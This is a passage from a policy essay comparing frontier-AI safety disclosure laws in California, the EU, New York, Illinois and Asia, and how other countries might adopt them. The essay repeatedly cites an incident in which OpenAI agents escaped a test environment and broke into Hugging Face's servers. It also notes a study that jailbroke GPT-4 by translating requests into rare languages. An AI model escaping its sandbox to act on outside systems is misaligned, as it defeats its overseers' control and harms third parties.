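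Lawyers disagree about whether the act covers these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The main problem, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), is that the agents escaped from a testing environment. Article 2 of the act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. OpenAI never meant to release the main model in its incident, so it has an obvious argument that the exemption applies.

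The Commission could reply that Article 55 requires developers to deal with systemic risks that may come from a model's "development", not just its sale, and that the Code covers a model's whole life, including the period before release. That argument is stronger for an early version of a product than for a prototype the company never sells. The Commission might do better to examine whether the incident exposed weaknesses in how OpenAI manages the models it already sells in Europe. California's law avoids this dispute because it expressly covers development.

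OpenAI filed its report even though the act may not have required it, according to Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*. If the five-day deadline had applied from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the breach, the report would have been due on 25 July. The Commission is still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic and could open formal investigations as early as December, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

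Fines would also create political friction with the United States. After Brussels announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. SaferAI and other groups are calling for early use of the new powers. Soares quotes SaferAI's Chloé Touzet, who expects the first three to six months of enforcement to "set the tone for years".

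### One release in California and the EU

In the earlier example, a company releases a model that scored 35% on a set of laboratory tasks related to biological weapons. The release date is 1 March 2027. Suppose the company used 2 × 10^26 operations to train the model, sells it in California and the EU, and has signed the Code.

| Item | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before launch | None | To the Commission, within two weeks of reaching 10^25 operations or knowing that the model will |
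| Framework | On the company's website, with permitted redactions | Unredacted, to the AI Office |
| Report on the model | Public by 1 March | To the AI Office by 1 March, or by 22 March with an interim report first |
| The 35% score | Public summary of the result | Full result, method, scoring and random samples, to the AI Office |
| Why the risk is acceptable | No separate argument required | Detailed argument, to the AI Office |
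| Outside evaluators | Public statement of how far they took part | Required, with two exceptions |
| Risk of mass manipulation | Nothing | Assessment, to the AI Office |
| Use inside the company | Confidential summaries of any risk assessments, to Cal OES | Description in the Model Report |
| Plans for the model | Nothing | Outline of the next six months, to the AI Office |
| What the public can read | Framework and transparency report | Summaries where necessary, and a summary of the training content |

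On 20 April the company raises its threshold for extra safeguards from 30% to 50%. It must send the AI Office the new framework and changelog by 27 April, while the public in California may have to wait until 20 May. The office could also question the change, because the Code requires a "state-of-the-art" framework and a justification for the company's risk tiers. California requires the company to publish a reason for the change but assigns no official to judge whether the reason is good.

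The upgraded model's higher score of 45% would probably count as a material change in its capabilities, so the company would have to finish a new risk assessment and update its Model Report before the 1 June launch. A European researcher who wanted to know about the higher threshold might learn more from the document California required the company to publish than from anything the EU required it to publish.

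### South Korea, Japan and China

The Asian rules give outsiders less information about catastrophic risk.

| | Public | Regulator only | Not required |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Notices that tell users they are dealing with AI | Results of risk management for the largest models | A public framework or risk report |
| Japan | Voluntary answers to an international questionnaire | No routine report on each model | Any compulsory risk report |
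| China | The regulator's list of registered services | Safety assessments and test materials | A public report on catastrophic risk |

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 applies to AI systems whose training exceeds a computing threshold, which the government set at 10^26 operations. To be covered, a system must also meet conditions on how advanced and risky it is. The developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

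The number matches California's, but the information goes to the government, as it does in the EU. The penalties are much weaker than California's or the EU's. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and a company faces it only for ignoring an order to correct a breach of Article 32. The ministry also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A large company's main reasons to comply are its reputation and its relationship with the government.

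Japan chose not to create binding duties of this kind. Its AI Promotion Act of 2025 directs companies to cooperate with government policy, and lets the government study cases where AI has harmed people's rights and then offer guidance. The act contains no fines. Japan can therefore change its approach quickly, but a company that refused to explain its safety practices would face little more than official disapproval.

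Japan has put more effort into international reporting. It led the Hiroshima Process during its 2023 presidency of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies. The process produced a code of conduct with eleven actions for developers of advanced AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) launched a reporting framework for the code in February 2025. Companies answer questions in seven areas, including how they identify risks, secure their models and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers.

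Participation is voluntary, and Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the 20 organisations in the first round. The common questions make their answers easier to compare than frameworks that each company organises in its own way. The answers describe a company's general practices, not the results for each new model, so they are closer to a short version of California's framework than to a transparency report.

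China requires checks before a public launch. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Under Article 17, a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, publishes lists of registered services but not the assessments behind them.

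The national standard for these assessments, GB/T 45654-2025, lists 31 risks, including discrimination, breaches of privacy and content that undermines state power. Testers put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. A Chinese chatbot may need official clearance that no US state requires, but it can get that clearance without anyone testing whether it could help make a biological weapon. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China, so in practice these rules affect their Chinese competitors.

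Chinese officials have begun to address catastrophic risk in the voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national standards committee released in September 2025. The framework discusses loss of control and the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It recommends precautions but does not require developers to publish their own frameworks or results.

### Why the US and European rules look alike

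All nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes that CSIS compared included a safety framework, some form of publication of that framework, risk assessment and measures to reduce risk. They differed in which companies, models and harms they covered. The EU covers more companies, models and harms than any US state law does.

CSIS argues that the rules have common features because they developed together, with many of the same people, companies and civil society groups helping to shape them. Bengio supported California's SB 1047 before he helped lead the drafting of the EU Code. Rishi Bommasani was a vice-chair of the Code's transparency group and one of the writers of the California Report. CSIS thinks the cause is probably not the "Brussels effect", the legal scholar Anu Bradford's name for the spread of EU rules to other countries. That spread can happen because companies follow EU rules everywhere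 or because other governments copy them.

The order of events mostly supports CSIS. SB 1047 proposed written safety protocols in early 2024, and sixteen companies promised at Seoul that May to publish frameworks, more than a year before the Code came out on 10 July 2025. Newsom signed SB 53 eleven weeks after the Code came out, so California's legislators could have borrowed from it. But SB 53 uses the 10^26 threshold from President Biden's executive order, not the EU's 10^25, and it omits the EU's provisions on manipulation, designating small models and giving a regulator the full report. If legislators had been copying the EU, they would probably have taken at least one of these.

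The named individuals are weaker evidence. Few people have expertise in frontier AI, so almost any two policies on it will share some advisers, whether or not those advisers caused the similarities. A person who works on both sides of the Atlantic can also bring European ideas to California, so shared authorship is hard to separate from EU influence. CSIS also has a practical reason to prefer its explanation, because it wants a US administration hostile to European regulation to adopt these measures and tells that administration not to see them as imported EU rules.

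Company practice may explain more than the influence of either the experts or the EU. Developers were already writing frameworks, governments at Seoul turned the practice into a shared commitment, and legislators on both continents built on it. California dropped compulsory audits, which would have gone further than most companies wanted. The EU kept outside evaluation despite companies' objections, so its rules go beyond what companies already did.

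EU rules could still have helped SB 53 indirectly, because a company that prepares a full Model Report for Brussels can write a summary for California with little extra work. OpenAI, for example, uses a single framework for both places. But this did not win OpenAI's support for SB 53, which it opposed despite signing the Code.

CSIS did not examine Asia, where the evidence is mixed. South Korea co-hosted the Seoul summit and adopted the American threshold, which fits an explanation based on shared discussions. China played a much smaller part in drafting the Western rules, and its binding requirements are very different from them. Yet its voluntary framework now covers some of the same catastrophic risks, which suggests that concern about them can spread without shared authors or EU pressure.

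## How another country could adopt the US state model

A legal transplant is a rule taken from one legal system into another. The Scottish legal historian Alan Watson popularised the term in 1974, arguing that most legal change happens through borrowing. His best-known critic, Pierre Legrand, replied that only a rule's wording can be transferred, because its meaning depends on the courts, officials and habits around it. Both views fit SB 53. A foreign parliament could easily copy most of the text, but the act also relies on institutions and other laws, including an attorney general who sues companies and a public records law that can keep reports secret.

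### The case for copying

The argument for copying the US state model has four premises: a model can do harm wherever people use it, its developer has already written a framework and a risk report for California, the developer can give the same documents to another government with little extra work, and a local law would give the country something it does not already get from California's.

The premise about harm is the easiest to accept, and it may be too narrow. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran mainly on a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a model can harm people in a country where nobody can buy it. Ziosi and colleagues expect many governments to want incident reports when a model causes serious harm within their borders. A reporting duty limited to models sold locally would miss some of these cases.

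The large American developers already have these documents, but Chinese developers may not. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the UK House of Commons' cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, warns that Chinese open-weight models are easy to adopt and difficult to control once released, and that foreign systems could become widely embedded in the British economy. No major Chinese developer has signed the EU Code of Practice. If such a company has never written a risk report, a new law would have to require one. Complying would cost that company more than it would cost a developer that already has a report, but the public would also learn more.

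The staff time needed to file in many countries depends on how closely each country follows the US state model. Suppose a developer makes ten filings a year and each takes five hours when the text is unchanged. Filing in 30 countries would take 1,500 hours, less than one employee's working year. If every country required its own risk assessment with each filing, and each assessment took 200 hours, the assessments would take 60,000 hours, the work of more than 30 full-time staff.

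So far, the US state laws have been similar enough to keep the added cost of complying with each one low. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls the three state acts substantially harmonised and says they have in effect set a national compliance standard. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Illinois senators it was open to the three states leading with "aligned frameworks", though it still preferred federal rules.

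Besides adding paperwork, wider adoption could make companies' frameworks less informative. If 30 governments could fine a company for breaking one sentence of its framework, its lawyers would have more reason to make that sentence vague. Readers everywhere, including in California, would then get the vaguer version.

### What a local law would add to a public website

People in any country can read a framework published on a public website. *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, an explainer from the United States Studies Centre, an Australian think tank, predicts that regulators and users overseas will benefit from the information SB 53 makes public. A foreign law that only required companies to publish the same information would therefore add almost nothing while California's law remained in force. The case for copying it depends on what else a local law could do.

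Only California's attorney general, who answers to Californians, can seek fines under SB 53. A local law would let another country's government take its own action against a company that lied about catastrophic risk or broke its framework. Many countries already ban misleading statements to consumers, which reduces the benefit of a new law. The law would add more when a company breaks its framework, because a company can break a promise without having lied when it made it.

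California's SB 53 does not include foreign governments among the bodies that may receive incident reports. If a frontier model shut down hospitals in Toronto and Sacramento on the same morning, Canadian officials would have no right under SB 53 to see the developer's report. New York's act lets the state's AI office send reports to "other governmental entities" at its discretion. These might include foreign governments, but a country relying on that discretion may learn of an incident late or not at all.

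A country that copied the incident rule would also copy its narrow definition of an incident, which led California officials to conclude that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face break-in. The country could avoid this by dropping the requirement that someone be hurt, as the FRONTIER Act would for stolen weights and loss of control.

Developers send California confidential summaries of the risks of models they use in-house. A foreign government that required the same summaries would learn things it could not learn from public sources, but it would need someone able to understand them. It might also be unable to enforce the requirement against a company working entirely in San Francisco.

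**Local languages and risks.** SB 53 requires a developer to list the languages its model supports, but not the languages in which it tested the safeguards. In 2023, researchers at Brown University got GPT-4 to answer most of a set of harmful requests by translating them into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. GPT-4 is now outdated, but a government whose citizens speak a less common language has good reason to ask whether anyone has repeated the test on a current model. A farming country might also want to know whether a model could help someone spread a livestock disease, which a developer focused on human deaths may not have tested. A country adopting SB 53 would have to add both questions to its own law. The language question would be easy to answer because the developer already knows which tests it ran.

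A federal law could preempt SB 53, and if developers then took down their frameworks, foreign readers would lose access to them too. A country's own law would still bind the companies it covers, including during the one-year gap that the FRONTIER Act would leave between state and federal duties. The more likely a country thinks Congress is to preempt SB 53, the more reason it has to pass its own law.

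Incident notices and insurance against repeal are the strongest of these reasons. Neither depends on making companies write a new public document.

### SB 53 clause by clause

Most of SB 53's technical wording would work anywhere. The parts that need rewriting mostly concern government.

| Provision in SB 53 | Does it travel? | What the adopting country has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Computing test of 10^26 operations | Yes | Who updates it if California changes its own |
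| Revenue test of $500 million | Yes, if it counts worldwide revenue | Which currency to use |
| Ten matters in the framework and the contents of transparency reports | Yes | Whether to add languages or local risks |
| More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Yes; harm in any country counts | Whether the scale suits a small country |
| Exclusion of lawful federal activity | No | Which governments to exempt, and under whose law |
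| Redactions for US national security | No | Whose security counts, and what to do about foreign secrecy laws |
| Reports to the Office of Emergency Services | No | Which office has the expertise and can keep secrets |
| Ban on false statements | Yes | Who brings the case |
| Protection for employees who report dangers | Partly | What happens to staff who work abroad |
| Exception for federal contracts | No | Whether any contract should override the act |
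| Plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster | Not needed | Nothing |

The US state model's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". Copied into Australian or Canadian law, those words would probably exempt that country's own federal government. They would have no meaning in the UK, which has no federal government. Changing the words to "the government of the United States" would exclude the risks that US military or intelligence use of a model creates for other countries. An ally might accept that, but it should do so deliberately. The natural adaptation is to exempt only the lawful activity of the adopting country's own government.

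A country that replaces "the national security of the United States" with its own security in the redaction rules would also need to allow redactions for secrets that foreign law protects. Suppose US law bars a developer from publishing details of a test on nuclear weapons design. California's act would let the developer redact them, but a British copy that allowed redactions only for British security or to comply with British law would force it to break one country's law or the other's. To stop companies from using the foreign-law exception too freely, the act could require them to tell the regulator privately which foreign law applies.

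**The office that receives reports.** In all three US states, the reports go to agencies whose main work is not AI. The UK, by contrast, has an AI Security Institute (AISI) with more than 100 technical specialists, but, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out, it is not a regulator, and companies cooperate with it voluntarily. A British law could send the reports to another body and let AISI staff read them. Any country would also need to exempt the reports from its freedom of information law, as California did, or companies would write them with press coverage in mind.

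If a country converts the $500 million revenue threshold into its own currency, exchange rates will affect which developers are covered. Suppose the UK set its threshold at £400 million when a pound was worth $1.25. If the pound rose to $1.35, the threshold would equal $540 million, and a developer with $520 million in revenue would count as large in California but not in the UK. Writing the threshold in dollars avoids this. Counting only local revenue would be a much worse mistake, because a developer that makes 2% of its sales in the country would not pass $500 million there until its worldwide revenue passed $25 billion.

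SB 53 protects safety staff only when they report to US authorities or to certain people inside the company, so it would not help an engineer in San Francisco who warned a British regulator. British employment law mainly protects people who work in Britain. Copying the clause would help staff at a developer's London office, but most of the people who know about a dangerous model may work elsewhere. The adopting country could at least bar its courts from enforcing a contract that forbids an employee to contact its regulator.

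**Contracts with the US government.** SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a developer's contract with a federal body. A foreign parliament that copied this clause unchanged might let a developer's contract with the US government override its own statute.

The harm threshold is easy to change on paper, but a different threshold would create new work for developers. A country of 400,000 people might reasonably think that 50 casualties is far too high. If it chose ten, a developer could no longer assume that its California assessment was sufficient and would have to do a new one.

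A drafter should also start from the law as enacted. The United States Studies Centre describes fines of up to $10 million and a power for the attorney general to adjust the definition of a large developer, but these provisions appeared only in earlier versions of the bill.

### New York and Illinois as completed transplants

New York drafted its own rules before it borrowed California's. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the original bill covered models that both exceeded 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes the memorandum in which Governor Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The state addressed her objection by switching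 to California's text, whose definitions companies were already learning to use.

New York's Legislature also copied from California's statement of purpose. California's list of areas where AI shows promise included "wildfire forecasting and prevention", a pressing subject in that state. New York kept the phrase and changed the next item from climate science to climate modelling.

The differences between the New York and California laws are more useful to a foreign drafter. New York limited its act to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, a limit that California's SB 53 does not spell out. It also kept a 72-hour incident deadline from its own bill and gave its office the power to write rules. California lets developers choose their own schedule for internal-use summaries, while New York requires the office to agree to it. Morrison Foerster notes that New York's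 act has no equivalent of California's protection for employees who report dangers.

Illinois legislators considered several versions. One bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act*, copied California's title and its public computing project, which it renamed ILCompute. It went to the House Rules Committee in February 2026 and did not advance further. Another, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have treated developers as complying if they agreed to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements. So at least one American legislator has considered accepting a foreign rule in place of a local one.

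SB 315, the Illinois bill that became law, borrowed from both the California and New York acts. Its employee protections come from California's, and its 72-hour deadline and disclosure statements match New York's. It replaced California's definition of AI with one already in Illinois law and let employees use a state workplace hotline. Its main addition was a yearly audit. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a developer can satisfy the Illinois law by following a federal scheme only if that scheme also requires independent audits, a condition absent from the other two acts.

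Dougherty reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. TechNet, an industry group, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Legislators still voted for the bill 52–5 in the Senate and 110–0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

These votes suggest that borrowed text is politically attractive, because a legislator can tell opponents that companies already comply with it elsewhere. But borrowing was easy for New York and Illinois. They share a federal government, a currency and a national security interest with California, so they could keep the American clauses word for word. Both kept California's definition of a critical safety incident. Four days after Illinois's governor signed SB 315, OpenAI's agents began running commands on Hugging Face's servers, an incident that showed how little the definition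 covers.

### An older Californian export

Other countries have adapted a California disclosure law before. The state's Transparency in Supply Chains Act of 2010 required large retailers and manufacturers to publish what they did about slavery and human trafficking among their suppliers. The UK adapted the idea in its Modern Slavery Act of 2015, and Australia adapted the British version in 2018.

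| | California, 2010 | UK, 2015 | Australia, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Retailers and manufacturers doing business in the state, with over $100 million in worldwide receipts | Businesses operating in the UK, with turnover of at least £36 million | Organisations with at least A$100 million in revenue |
| Content | Five fixed topics | The steps taken, or a statement that there were none | Fixed list of criteria |
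| Where to publish | Company website | Company website | Public government register |
| Sanction for not reporting | Court order to comply | Court order to comply | No fine; the minister can name the company |

The law changed each time another country adopted it. The UK extended it to every kind of business but made the topics optional, so a company could comply by stating that it had done nothing. Australia made the topics compulsory again and collected the statements in one place, but neither country added fines.

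Compliance was poor. The independent review of the UK act, published in 2019, estimated that 40% of eligible companies were not complying at all. In Australia, *Paper Promises?*, a 2022 study by the Human Rights Law Centre and partner organisations, examined statements from 102 companies in sectors with well-known risks. It found that 77% had not addressed all the compulsory criteria and 52% had failed to identify obvious risks. These percentages don't show which law worked better, because the British figure covers companies that broke the law outright, while the Australian figures describe flaws in statements from a selected group. A government-commissioned review in 2023 found no hard evidence that the Australian act had yet caused meaningful change for people living in modern slavery, and it recommended penalties.

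The comparison with AI is stronger for the content of disclosures than for whether companies publish them. The slavery laws cover thousands of companies, so officials may not notice when one publishes nothing, but with only a handful of frontier developers, a missing framework would be obvious within days. SB 53 also has fines and requires a company to follow what it wrote. The Australian finding about content is more worrying, because a company can publish on time and still leave out the risk that matters. A country that copies a disclosure law should expect to receive the documents and should focus its effort on what they contain.

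### The UK

The argument is furthest along in the UK, where the government has not been consistent. In September a spokesperson said that ministers should not assume existing law would always be sufficient, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the government could not rely solely on AI companies to assess and manage the risks (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). He promised a specialist team for major incidents involving AI agents and said he would consider how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could better protect essential services.

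A new clause for that bill followed within days. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reports that it would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their platforms, wherever the companies are. This is quite unlike SB 53 because officials would check for themselves, and inspection alone does not produce public disclosures.

The Commons committee's November report lists ten gaps in British law. A copy of SB 53 would directly address two of them: the lack of compulsory incident reporting and weak protection for whistleblowers. It would partly address three others: defining unacceptable harm, controlling models inside the company, and requiring safety evidence before release. It would do nothing about access to models, independent verification, the power to stop a release, the inability to recall open-weight models, or compensation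 for victims. Adding Illinois's audit would help a little with verification. The committee also proposes a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, so it would see a disclosure law as only a small part of the answer.

The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a new frontier AI law on 6 December. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, reports that he feared losing access to the most advanced models and opposed legally requiring independent testing before release. He also said that proposing rules with no one to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, quotes him as saying that dealing with the risks is "not as easy" as passing a law. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold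 in Britain. The head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, had called that week for testing before release to become the norm, which would not necessarily require a law.

Reynolds is right that a British law would not remove the risks. The claim that there is no one to regulate is weaker, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. His fear that Britain would lose access to models is much more convincing for compulsory testing than for disclosure. Testing can delay a launch in Britain, and a company might skip the country rather than wait. A developer that already publishes a framework for California would gain very little by leaving Britain to avoid disclosing the same framework.

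Constantin makes a stronger argument about AISI, reporting that officials worry it could lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator. Companies voluntarily let British experts test some models before release, and SB 53 does not give Californian officials that access. A government could be worse off if it gave up such access for a legal right to summaries. But it would face that trade only if companies chose to withdraw access in response to legislation, and the committee objects that the current arrangement leaves that choice to them.

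### Canada and Australia

Canada came closer to passing a law. Its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of a bill introduced in 2022, would have required companies to publish a plain-language description of each "high-impact" AI system and tell the minister about material harm. Yoshua Bengio urged Parliament to pass it. Civil society groups and some business leaders objected that it left most of the detail to later regulations and that the government had consulted too few people. The bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, and the government had not introduced a successor by the end of that year. The bill differed considerably from SB 53 because it was organised around how AI is used rather than the scale of training.

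In September 2024 Australia's government proposed ten compulsory guardrails for high-risk AI, including testing and transparency, and considered applying them to the most capable general-purpose models. The Productivity Commission, its economic advisory body, urged it to pause the plan. Ed Husic, the minister who launched the proposal, continued to argue for a dedicated AI law after leaving office. In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the government chose to rely on existing laws and a new AI Safety Institute.

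Governor Newsom has encouraged other jurisdictions to use SB 53 as a blueprint, according to the United States Studies Centre. The Canadian and Australian proposals were broader than SB 53, and opponents attacked them partly for that breadth. A narrow disclosure bill covering a few foreign companies would do less, but it would avoid many of those objections.

### Four designs for a country without frontier developers

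Most countries have no company that trains frontier models and no institute like AISI. Such a country could choose among four designs, which differ most in what happens when something goes wrong. It could copy SB 53 in full, adapted as above. It could require developers to file locally the documents they have already published elsewhere. It could make those documents a condition of selling AI to the government. Or it could sign a voluntary agreement with each developer.

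| Event | Full copy | Local filing duty | Procurement condition | Voluntary agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company lies about a catastrophic risk | Fine | Fine, if the law punishes false filings | Contract claim, or no more contracts | Bad publicity |
| A serious incident occurs | Notice by a legal deadline | Notice only if the law adds one | Notice if the contract requires it | Notice if the company keeps its word |
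| Congress blocks SB 53 | Duty continues | Duty may become empty | Duty lasts as long as the contract | Company may withdraw |
| People download a Chinese open-weight model | Covered on paper | Perhaps nothing to file | Not covered if the government buys nothing | Developer has little reason to sign |
| Burden on the government | An office with AI experts | A small registry | Better contracts | Negotiation |

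Copying the full model would give a country the widest powers, but these are also the easiest to waste without enough expert staff. Even the European AI Office has too few safety staff to examine everything closely. A small country that received confidential summaries from every developer might have no staff who could tell which ones were alarming.

The procurement condition is the quickest to introduce, because a finance ministry can often change its contract terms without new legislation. A contract can also require things that SB 53 does not, such as notice within a day if a model the government uses starts behaving dangerously. The condition's strength depends on how much the government buys. A developer that earns only $3 million a year from a country's ministries might give up the business rather than make a risky promise.

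A voluntary agreement makes most sense for a government that can offer something in return, such as skilled testers. A country without them has less to bargain with and may get little more than a signed statement.

The local filing duty achieves the most for the effort it requires, provided that the law lists the required contents itself and accepts a Californian document as one way of supplying them. If it simply required "the documents published under California's act", Congress could make it ineffective by blocking that act. The local law should also punish false filings and require prompt notice of serious incidents that affect the country, whether or not anyone has died. Such a law could fit on a few pages, and it would give officials a warning when something has gone wrong and a filing duty that does not depend on Washington, neither of which they can get from a company's website.

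## When one country's rules apply to a service used worldwide

A filing requirement in Britain or Kenya would mostly apply to companies in the United States and China. A country's claim to documents is strongest when the developer offers a model there, and its claim to an incident report is strongest when the incident has harmed people there. Both claims are hard to enforce against a company with no staff, money or customers in the country. A developer's home government has far more power over it. In June 2026, for example, a US order aimed at foreign users led Anthropic to switch off two of its models for everyone.

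### Claiming a company and collecting a fine

A country can effectively apply its law to a foreign company only if the law's text covers the company, international law allows the country to regulate it, and the country is able to enforce the law.

In September 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company in New York, €30.5 million for collecting photographs of faces from the internet. EU privacy law expressly covers foreign companies that monitor people in the EU, and the Netherlands had a reasonable claim to protect its own residents. But Clearview said it had no office or customers in the EU and called the decision unenforceable. The authority said it would look into holding the company's directors personally responsible.

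International law requires a genuine connection between a country and whatever it regulates. The connection is usually that the conduct took place on the country's territory, that the company has that country's nationality, or that conduct abroad had substantial effects at home. American courts did much to establish effects at home as a basis for regulation. In *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1945), Judge Learned Hand applied US competition law to an agreement that foreign companies had made abroad, because they intended it to affect American imports and it did.

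A government's power to enforce its rules abroad is narrower than its power to make them. It may not send inspectors into another country without permission, and courts generally refuse to collect another government's fines. California's statute on recognising foreign money judgments excludes such fines. A British regulator that fined a San Francisco developer £1 million would have to find company assets in Britain to collect from, or rely on the company's wish to keep doing business there.

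### The possible links

A jurisdictional link is the fact that brings a company under a country's law. A legislature has five obvious candidates.

A country can apply its rules to developers incorporated there. Anyone can find out where a company is registered, and its home government can enforce almost any rule against it. But very few countries are home to a frontier developer.

A country could apply its rules to any model trained on its territory. Coverage would then depend on where the data centre is, and the developer can copy the finished weights elsewhere. A country that used only this test would mainly discourage companies from building data centres there.

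A company that sells access to its model in a country has chosen to do business there, knows that local law may apply, and has revenue to lose.

**Users.** A rule based on users covers more than one based on sales, because people may use a model that isn't offered in their country, through a foreign friend's account or software that hides their location. But a developer may not know that it has any users in the country.

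A link based on effects covers harm from any model, wherever the model is. Its weakness is that a risk report is due before any harm has happened.

The existing laws combine these links in different ways:

| Law | What brings a developer under it | Local contact for a foreign company |
|---|---|---|
| California | Training a frontier model, with no stated place | None |
| New York | A model developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state | Named contacts, who may be elsewhere |
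| Illinois | No general territorial limit; registration uses New York's test | Named contacts, who may be elsewhere |
| EU | Placing a model on the EU market | A representative in the EU |
| South Korea | Conduct that affects the Korean market or users, even from abroad | A domestic agent, for the largest foreign companies |

SB 53's definition of a frontier developer has no territorial limit. Read literally, the law would require a French company with no Californian customers to publish a framework. A court would probably read it more narrowly, because California courts presume that the Legislature did not intend a statute to govern events outside the state unless the statute's language, purpose, subject matter or history shows otherwise. In *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), the California Supreme Court refused to apply the state's Unfair Competition Law to overtime that Oracle's out-of-state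 employees had worked outside California, even though Oracle had its headquarters there.

The presumption should not help a French company that sells to Californians, because part of the release takes place in California. A law firm's briefing on JD Supra predicts that the state will apply SB 53 to companies selling there, as it does with other laws. If a company sells nothing in California, the state could argue that catastrophes cross borders and that the act's purpose requires a wide reading, but it would have little else to rely on. In his signing statement, quoted by the Future of Privacy Forum, Governor Newsom spoke of shaping AI policy "beyond our borders", but he was recommending the law as a blueprint, and a governor's remark is weak evidence of what legislators meant.

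New York avoided most of this uncertainty by writing a territorial limit into its act. MultiState thinks the limit could also help the act survive a challenge over interstate commerce. Developers and the state may still disagree about what "operating" means in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Suppose an agent runs on computers in Texas and logs in to a bank's servers in Manhattan. The developer would argue that the model operates in Texas, where the computers are. If New York persuaded a court that the model also operates in Manhattan, the state would have something close to an effects rule.

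The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Supplying a model for free can count if done in the course of commercial activity. A company outside the EU must first appoint a representative inside it. The representative keeps the technical documents for ten years, answers the AI Office's questions, and must resign and tell the office if the company breaches its duties. Officials therefore have a contact in the EU, but any fine still falls on the company.

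### Four cases

The links produce very different results when a developer is outside the country. Here the country is Britain, which has no such law yet.

| Link | US model used only in-house | Chinese open-weight model downloaded in London | Model sold through another firm's cloud | Model withheld from Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | US only | China only | Developer's home country only | Developer's home country only |
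| Training | Wherever training took place | Wherever training took place | Wherever training took place | Wherever training took place |
| Offering | No country | Arguably Britain | Britain, if indirect sales count | Not Britain |
| Users | Wherever its staff use it | Britain, though the developer may not know | Britain | Britain only if people get round the block |
| Effects | Britain, if it could cause harm there | Britain, if it could cause harm there | Britain, if it could cause harm there | Britain, if it could cause harm there |

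If OpenAI's agents had broken into the computer systems of a hospital in Leeds instead of Hugging Face, Britain could have claimed that its rules applied only because of the effects there, since OpenAI was not offering the in-house prototype in Britain or anywhere else.

Competition law offers a precedent for acting before harm occurs. Governments routinely require foreign companies to file documents before they merge. In *Gencor v Commission* (1999), an EU court upheld the Commission's right to block a merger of South African platinum businesses because it would foreseeably have an immediate and substantial effect in Europe. But those companies sold platinum in Europe, whereas a developer does not sell its in-house model to anyone. If a foreseeable risk of catastrophe were enough to give a country jurisdiction, every country could demand a report on every frontier model in every laboratory.

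A country has a much stronger claim to disclosure after an attack. Britain could reasonably require any developer whose model had disrupted a British hospital to report it within days. SB 53 already goes slightly in this direction. It requires developers to warn an authority within 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death, and that authority need not be American. But the act does not clearly require them to warn British authorities, since a developer could argue that telling the FBI was enough.

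Routine information about in-house models will have to come through the governments of the countries where developers work. The EU has largely accepted this limit. The AI Act's preamble excludes models used purely for internal processes, unless those processes are essential to providing a product or service to others or affect people's rights.

Moonshot, a Chinese company, lets anyone download its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. Publishing the weights counts as deployment under SB 53 even if nobody pays, but Moonshot would also have to meet the computing and revenue tests.

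If a British law used the same tests and Moonshot met them, Britain would have a fair claim based on offering, especially if the company advertised to British businesses or sold them support. The claim would be hard to enforce, because a company with no British assets could ignore a fine, and blocking its website would not remove copies people had already downloaded.

In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek how its chatbot handled personal data. DeepSeek's companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The authority ordered them to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. Anyone in Italy could still download the weights and run the model without DeepSeek's involvement.

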